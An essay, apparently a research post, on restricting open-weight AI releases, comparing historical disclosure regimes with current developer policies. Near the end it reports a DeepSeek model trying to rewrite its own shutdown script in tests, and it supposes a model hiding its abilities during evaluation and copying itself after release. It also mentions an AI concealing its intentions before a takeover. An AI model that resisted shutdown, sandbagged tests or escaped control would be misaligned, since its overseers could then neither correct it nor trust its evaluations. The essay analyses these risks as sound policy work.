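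Researchers and companies gradually settled on a compromise in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, then publishes the details after a fixed time, usually whether or not a fix is ready. CERT adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws, chose 90 days. In January 2015 the team published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft complained, but other companies saw that Google would keep to its deadline.

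A disclosure deadline gives a software company a reason to fix a flaw quickly, because the flaw will be published even if the company does nothing. Under the export rules, delay hurt Bernstein instead, since his program stayed unpublished for as long as officials failed to decide. A researcher who accepts a disclosure deadline waits a few months to publish but still gets the credit, and many companies now also pay a reward.

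No law imposed this arrangement, and it has lasted for more than two decades. Many researchers who once praised immediate publication came to consider it irresponsible, so the norm changed. The arrangement has gaps, since some people still publish at once and others secretly sell flaws to governments or criminals. The restriction is also mild, because the details nearly always become public eventually.

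### H5N1 flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

The US government had helped fund both projects and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to examine the papers. In December 2011 the board asked the journals to print the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see those details would receive them separately.

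The board could not enforce its request. Both teams disagreed with it but began preparing shortened papers, and the editor of *Science* said that the journal's response would depend on the government creating a proper system for sharing the omitted details. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment to give governments time to discuss it.

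Nobody managed to create the sharing system. It needed someone to decide which laboratories and health agencies qualified, and a way to stop hundreds of recipients from passing the details on. In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. They thought countries with infected poultry needed to know which mutations to look for. Critics noted that many of the experts were flu researchers, which made the meeting likely to favour publication.

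Fouchier also clarified that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, so it seemed less dangerous than early reports had suggested. The advisory board read revised versions of both papers in March and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had meanwhile insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his final manuscript abroad, and he obtained one under protest.

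The pause in research lasted longer than the attempt to restrict publication. The researchers extended it to about a year, ending it in January 2013 after several governments had reviewed their safety rules. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on flu and two other groups of viruses. Like the NSA, the government found it easier to influence research through something it controlled, in this case funding, than to persuade researchers to leave out results they already had.

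### What separated the outcomes

The four fields compare as follows:

| | Fission | Cryptography | Software flaws | H5N1 flu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm of publishing | Strong | Strong in universities, absent in government | Strong among many researchers, disputed by companies | Strong |
| Who had to agree | A few laboratories and journals | A few dozen researchers, later a worldwide industry | One researcher and one company at a time | Two teams and two journals |
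| Visible danger | Disputed in 1939, obvious in 1940 | Mostly hidden from the public | Frequent attacks | A deadly virus, but disputed results |
| Commercial users | None yet | Few in 1977, very many by 1999 | Many, and most gained from a delay | Few |
| Partial restriction | Delay with credit preserved | Voluntary review | Delay with a deadline | Details for selected readers only |
| Did it hold? | Not in 1939, but from 1940 until after the war | For about a decade | Mostly | No, but the research pause lasted a year |

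The strength of a field's norm of openness is a poor guide to whether it later accepted restriction. Few people believed in publication more firmly than Fermi and Lawrence, yet American physicists accepted censorship within weeks in 1940. The danger had become much easier to see, and fewer people had to agree because scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when the war began. An American who stayed silent no longer risked being beaten to publication by scientists in Paris. The offer to preserve physicists' credit cannot explain the change, because Weisskopf had made the same offer a year earlier without success.

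Only two teams and two journals had to agree to restrict the H5N1 research, but the restriction depended on a system for sharing details with many others, so involving few people was not enough by itself. A restriction can also work with thousands of people, as in software, if each agreement involves only two of them.

Commercial users' influence depended on their interests. Companies that sold or used encryption lost money under the export rules and fought them. Delayed disclosure gave software companies time to fix flaws, and their customers were usually safer when a fix came out before the details of the flaw.

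Cryptography is the best evidence for the lock-in claim. Early publication helped create an industry, which then made the remaining restrictions too costly to keep. Fission is evidence against the claim, because physicists withheld the later discoveries that mattered most for building a bomb even after a year of open publication. In software, a restriction replaced a well-established custom of publishing immediately.

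We cannot estimate from these four cases how likely a restriction on AI would be to succeed. If fission and software count as successes and the other two as failures, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 7% to 93%, even if the cases had been drawn at random. They were not. They are well known because people argued about them in public, and a field that quietly kept something back would be harder to find. The comparison also uses five features to explain four outcomes, so many explanations would fit. The outcomes themselves depend on the date chosen, since a historian writing in 1982 would have counted the review of cryptography papers as a success.

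### Which features open-weight AI shares

Open-weight AI resembles 1990s cryptography most closely in having commercial users who have already organised to defend it. But foreign customers who could not buy strong American encryption were often offered a weaker version, whereas a company that cannot download a new model can often pay for a closed one that is at least as capable. Having that alternative should make some businesses less determined to fight a restriction on weights, though not those that need privacy or low prices.

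AI is closer to fission in the number of developers who would have to agree, because few companies publish models near the frontier. But these companies are in rival countries, and no war has stopped their competitors from publishing. Moonshot or Alibaba would be in Joliot's position if an American asked it to hold back a model that its rivals might publish first. Joliot's condition that a pact include every capable laboratory is close to Amodei's view that mandatory testing must be global.

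The danger of open AI models is about as visible as the danger of fission was in 1939. Tests such as those of GLM-5.3 show what could go wrong, but people still disagree about how much harm will follow. A disaster traced to an open model could change opinions as quickly as the fall of France changed those of physicists. The norm of publishing seems weaker in AI than it was among physicists, since OpenAI and Meta closed their best models without suffering much for it.

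AI developers can also choose among several partial restrictions, including a delay like the one for software flaws. They can describe a model in a paper and sell access to it while keeping the weights private. By contrast, Turner could not explain how to make plutonium without giving the method away, and Fouchier's critics wanted him to leave out the details that other scientists needed to check his work. A delay helps less when nothing can be repaired in the meantime. Ninety days may be enough to fix the software flaws that a new AI model finds, but not to produce a vaccine.

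## Restricting early, waiting, or setting conditions in advance

If open release gets harder to restrict as it spreads, people who worry about dangerous models have to decide when to act. They can oppose open releases now, while the models are still fairly harmless, to make later ones easier to refuse. They can wait until nearly everyone sees the danger. Or they can accept open release for now and try to set conditions in advance for stopping it.

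### Restricting early to set a precedent

A government that has blocked one model has staff who know how to do it and a precedent to cite. Restricting open models is also easier before many businesses depend on them.

Supporters of openness may also become harder to persuade over time. In a 2023 online exchange, one participant predicted that supporters would treat every release without a catastrophe as more proof that openness is safe. Supporters later did something similar with NTIA's 2024 advice against restriction, quoting it without its plan for restricting models if the evidence changed.

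Greenblatt rejects this argument in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*. He argues that campaigners who want a precedent have to start a big fight over models that may do more good than harm, so they may have little faith in their own demands. Even if they win, he thinks the precedent will have little effect on later decisions. He is also unsure whether campaigning against open models is ever productive.

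He applies this to models that could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons, even though he expects those models to cause many deaths. Companies are now writing their safety policies, and he advises against pressing them to promise not to publish such models. But he does not object to people simply saying that they find a release unacceptably dangerous.

An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an early campaign has a probability p of getting a useful model blocked, which costs society benefits of 24. Winning raises the chance that a government will later block a dangerous model, which would otherwise cause a loss of 600, by Δ. Losing lowers that chance by δ, because it shows politicians that opposing open models is unpopular. Before counting the cost of the campaign itself, its value is

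p(600Δ − 24) − (1 − p)600δ.

| Chance of winning (p) | Effect of winning on the later chance (Δ) | Effect of losing (δ) | Value of the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | +10 points | none | 10.8 |
| 30% | +20 points | none | 28.8 |
| 30% | +20 points | −5 points | 7.8 |
| 10% | +20 points | −5 points | −17.4 |

Greenblatt mainly objects that Δ is small. If Δ is below four percentage points, even a campaign that is certain to win does harm. The last two rows show that a campaign that is unlikely to win can be worse than none, because defeat also sets a precedent.

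The nearest thing to a real test of early restriction is OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2. Four years later, Meta released the much stronger Llama 2 for anyone to download. One case can't establish the size of Δ, but the precedent doesn't seem to have restrained other developers much.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that some people should say in advance that publishing very capable models is a terrible idea, so that others will listen to them after something goes wrong. This would take less effort than a campaign.

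### Waiting until the danger is plain

Another participant in the 2023 exchange thought supporters of openness were holding on to a norm that had worked very well for almost every earlier technology and was still producing useful safety research. The participant expected them to change their minds once the danger became concrete and their colleagues began to worry, because most people care less about abstract arguments than AI safety researchers do and more about what those around them think. In this participant's view, attacking the supporters before then would only make them defend their group.

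This fits Bicchieri's account of norms, in which people conform because they expect others to, so a norm can collapse quickly once those expectations change. The other participant replied that no prominent supporter of openness had named a realistic event, short of mass death, that would change their mind. Even if a crisis did change their minds, someone would need to have a plan ready. The example of physicists in 1940 supports both sides, because they accepted censorship within weeks, but Gregory Breit had already prepared a system for it.

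The writer Scott Alexander makes the fullest case for waiting in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay of August 2026. He thinks the public hates paying to prepare for a disaster but is eager to act, and often overreacts, after a small one, which he calls the "first foreshock". He argues that preventive campaigns are thankless and use up political goodwill, so he would save them for dangers where acting after the first foreshock would be too late.

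He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a danger because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. He does not think hacking with open models is one, because although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

Biological attacks worry him more, but he takes comfort from Wikipedia's list of such attacks by non-state attackers, in which the median number of deaths is zero. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects a government to panic and "ban everything" as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax mailing kills two people.

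Alexander also thinks an early campaign to restrict open models would fail, because the companies and people who support them are powerful and sure they are right. He would honestly state his prediction rather than campaign. He has some sympathy for these supporters, since open weights are the only way for people to truly own an AI model, and he thinks it is worth finding out whether defenders can manage without a ban.

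He was more worried in 2016, when he objected to OpenAI's plan to be open. He assumed then that advanced AI would consist of algorithms, and that anyone who had them could become a leading developer. Now that progress depends on enormous amounts of computing power, most people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one.

#### Whether the warning comes in time

Alexander himself raises the best counterargument, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the model that doubles an attacker's effectiveness and the model that multiplies it by a thousand. If attempts occur at random at an average rate of r a year, and the interval lasts T years, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is e<sup>−rT</sup>.

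| AI-assisted attempts a year | No warning in six months | No warning in two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 90% | 67% |
| 1 | 61% | 14% |
| 3 | 22% | 0.2% |

Nobody knows either number. Alexander expects attempts to become more common as they become more effective, which would move the world down the table. But an attempt can serve as a warning only if investigators notice it and trace it to an AI model, which lowers the effective rate. He adds that hacking alone will probably get the public's attention. So far, hacking has not changed the American government's approach to open models much, even after the findings on GLM-5.3, though no attack has yet done the sort of damage he has in mind.

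Even an early warning can come after a model's weights have been released. If an open model helps with the first attack, a ban will stop its successors but leave that model and every weaker one in circulation. People may then find better ways to use it, as Epoch AI did when it got GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox two months after the model's release. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if society could live permanently with the model that prompted the warning. That seems likely for a model that helps with hacking, because companies can repair their software, but much less likely for one that could help start a pandemic.

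Supporters of openness have their own reason to dislike this plan. If Alexander is right, the rule that follows an attack will be broad and hurried, and it may last. They might do better to agree to narrow conditions beforehand.

### Proposals for conditional openness

Bostrom recommended "openness for now" in slides from January 2017 (Bostrom, in *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*). He wanted the leading research groups to use the time to develop the ability to withhold their science and algorithms until it was safe.

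In his paper on openness, Bostrom explains why early openness might have little downside. If dangerous AI is still far off, other developers will learn today's methods before the final stage anyway. But he also saw that a developer that can close whenever it likes has not really promised to share anything. To address this, the slides suggest a separate, credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI and influence over it. A laboratory could then keep its code private without keeping all the gains. The slides don't explain how to make such a commitment credible, or how to create the ability to stop.

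#### Waiting for defences or for a date

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more definite condition, based on how cryptographers handle flaws in widely used methods. The developer would identify and disclose the threats its model made possible. It could publish the weights once society had protected itself against them. If a model could write convincing fraudulent emails, for example, email companies would first improve their filters.

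A cryptographer who finds a flaw can set a deadline for others to fix it. Marks's plan has no deadline, so the people who are supposed to build the defences could delay a release indefinitely by doing nothing. He suggested that governments fine companies that delayed. But he only half endorsed the plan, because testers might miss a threat. A model might also be safe when released and become dangerous a few months later, when someone combined it with a better closed model.

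A critic pointed out that if the plan did have deadlines, they could pass before the defences were ready. Suppose everyone agrees that four years is enough to prepare for a biological threat. Four years later the defences are unbuilt, and the developer asks to publish anyway because it has waited as agreed. Making release depend on finished defences would avoid this problem, but it could keep a model closed indefinitely. The choice depends on whether it is worse to release a model too early or to keep it closed too long, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology.

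The AI researcher Richard Ngo took up Marks's idea but preferred a fixed delay, during which defenders could use the model through its developer's service before anyone could download it. He thought the law would need to require this only if open models seemed likely to catch up with closed ones. Ideally, he said, open models would trail by a year or two, as they already did. In 2026 the gap was roughly three to eight months, so by Ngo's own reasoning the case for a compulsory delay is stronger now than when he made the proposal.

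#### Tiers of access

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose replacing the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. Most models would stay open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers whose identity and purpose the developer had checked could download it. UK Biobank already shares its health data on half a million people this way. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a controlled environment without getting the weights. A model would stay closed if no arrangement made it safe.

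Under this scheme, the burden of proof is on the developer to show that a release is safe. Özcan and colleagues want government testing institutes to develop the thresholds. They accept that future models may exceed every safe tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. This loss of access is the main objection to the scheme for anyone worried about concentrated power.

One company's caution achieves little by itself. In May 2025 Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make weapons. By July an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on an index of general ability. General ability isn't the same as the ability to help people make weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required anyone to check before releasing it.

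### What would stop a release in practice

#### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025, citing safety, and released it in August. In between, it tested how dangerous a hostile user could make the model, using a method that Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They trained one version by trial and error on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They trained another on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find hidden text.

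OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company tested whether these versions reached "High" capability, a level of danger defined in its safety policy. Its internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the versions did not reach that level, even when trained with OpenAI's own advanced methods.

The test results contributed to the decision to publish. A High result would have been a reason not to publish, regardless of what other companies had released. OpenAI also compared its model with other open models, but that test gets easier to pass as rivals publish stronger ones.

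#### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published the most detailed rules for open releases on 3 December 2026. It recommitted to open weights, but its models now need separate approvals for use through its own service and for publication. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes how the company will compare each new model with the best open and closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The result in each area puts the model in one of three tiers.

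| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the best open model | Its standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model but below the leading closed ones | A study of how close the model is to unacceptable danger, measures to reduce the risk, tests without the filters of DeepSeek's service, and approval by its ethics committee |
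| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and a documented safety margin between the model and unacceptable danger |

Concordia AI, an outside organisation that DeepSeek had hired, found that one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 12% of tests with filters and 40% of tests without them. The tests without filters matter because people who download a model don't get the filters.

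The border between L1 and L2 depends on the best open model, so it moves whenever anyone publishes a better one. Suppose the best open model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks. A DeepSeek model that completes 45% is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes a model that completes 50%, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, although it is as dangerous as before. Each such release relaxes the rule for the next one, which is a form of lock-in that doesn't require a norm or a lobby.

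DeepSeek has partly guarded against this. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company will also record how much a model adds to the accumulated risk, and will block any release whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable. But the company decides what is unacceptable. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, research, product and operations teams, and will rely on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a published L3 model had passed properly.

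#### Moonshot's filtering

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of withholding the model, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions. It still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth of hacking ability in open models but didn't stop it.

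Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, this limit would still allow an open model that equalled the best closed one. Moonshot's restraint may also be partly a response to the government, which had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier.

Alibaba and Tencent have also released models with weaker hacking skills, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. It cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found that only 3.6%, or about 31, came with published safety test results. American developers have also been inconsistent about publishing safety results. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

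#### Whether a threshold has ever stopped one

No developer seems to have announced that it cancelled an open release because the model crossed a stated threshold. DeepSeek's policy is too new to have been tested, and Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that the company has not named any model it will keep closed. Developers may have cancelled releases quietly, since they have little reason to publicise a model they will not release.

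Safety concerns can stop the release of a closed model. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping to its authorised task and telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). But those faults would also have annoyed paying customers, so OpenAI gave up less by holding the model back than a developer would by withholding a popular and reliable one.

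The lack of cancelled releases is harder to excuse because an open model has already come near a dangerous level. GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome, and no threshold stopped Z.ai from publishing it.

Greenblatt thinks people should put pressure on companies at this point by criticising any developer that breaks its own safety policy, runs poor tests, or weakens a threshold without publicly explaining the real downsides. This meets less resistance than an early ban because the company has already agreed to the rule. But it works only if outsiders can see the test results, and it gives developers a reason to promise very little.

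A test run in good faith can still give the wrong result. Another commenter on his post worried that a model could deliberately hide its abilities during testing, pass, and copy itself across the internet once its weights were public. Deadlines and thresholds don't help if the measurement is wrong, so a developer that takes this possibility seriously would need a wide safety margin.

### Which response suits which kind of lock-in

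Restricting early makes most sense to someone who thinks the norm of open release is the obstacle to later restriction and that every harmless release strengthens it. Someone who agrees but expects the norm to collapse after the first serious attack should wait with a proposal ready.

Waiting looks worse if the obstacle to restriction is money. Open models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway nearly tripled between July and September 2026, and businesses that build on these models will have more to lose each year. An early ban would already meet organised opposition. Conditions on models that don't exist yet should meet less, because no one's product depends on those models. Some companies will still defend future models, as start-ups did when they fought SB 1047.

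If the main difficulty is that released weights cannot be recalled and rivals keep publishing, a precedent in one country will achieve little, and so will a threshold that rises with every rival's release. Fixed limits on particular abilities would then be a better approach, but the main developers in both the United States and China would have to adopt the same limits. Spending on defences would also make sense, whether or not any restriction passes.

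People who doubt that lock-in is strong can wait to act on most dangers, because they expect developers and governments to change course when they need to. But changing course after release wouldn't remove the copies people already have, so they still have reason to want models tested for biological weapons risks before release. Alexander might not object to such tests, since he won't campaign against open models but is willing to support policies that are good for other reasons and happen to restrict them.
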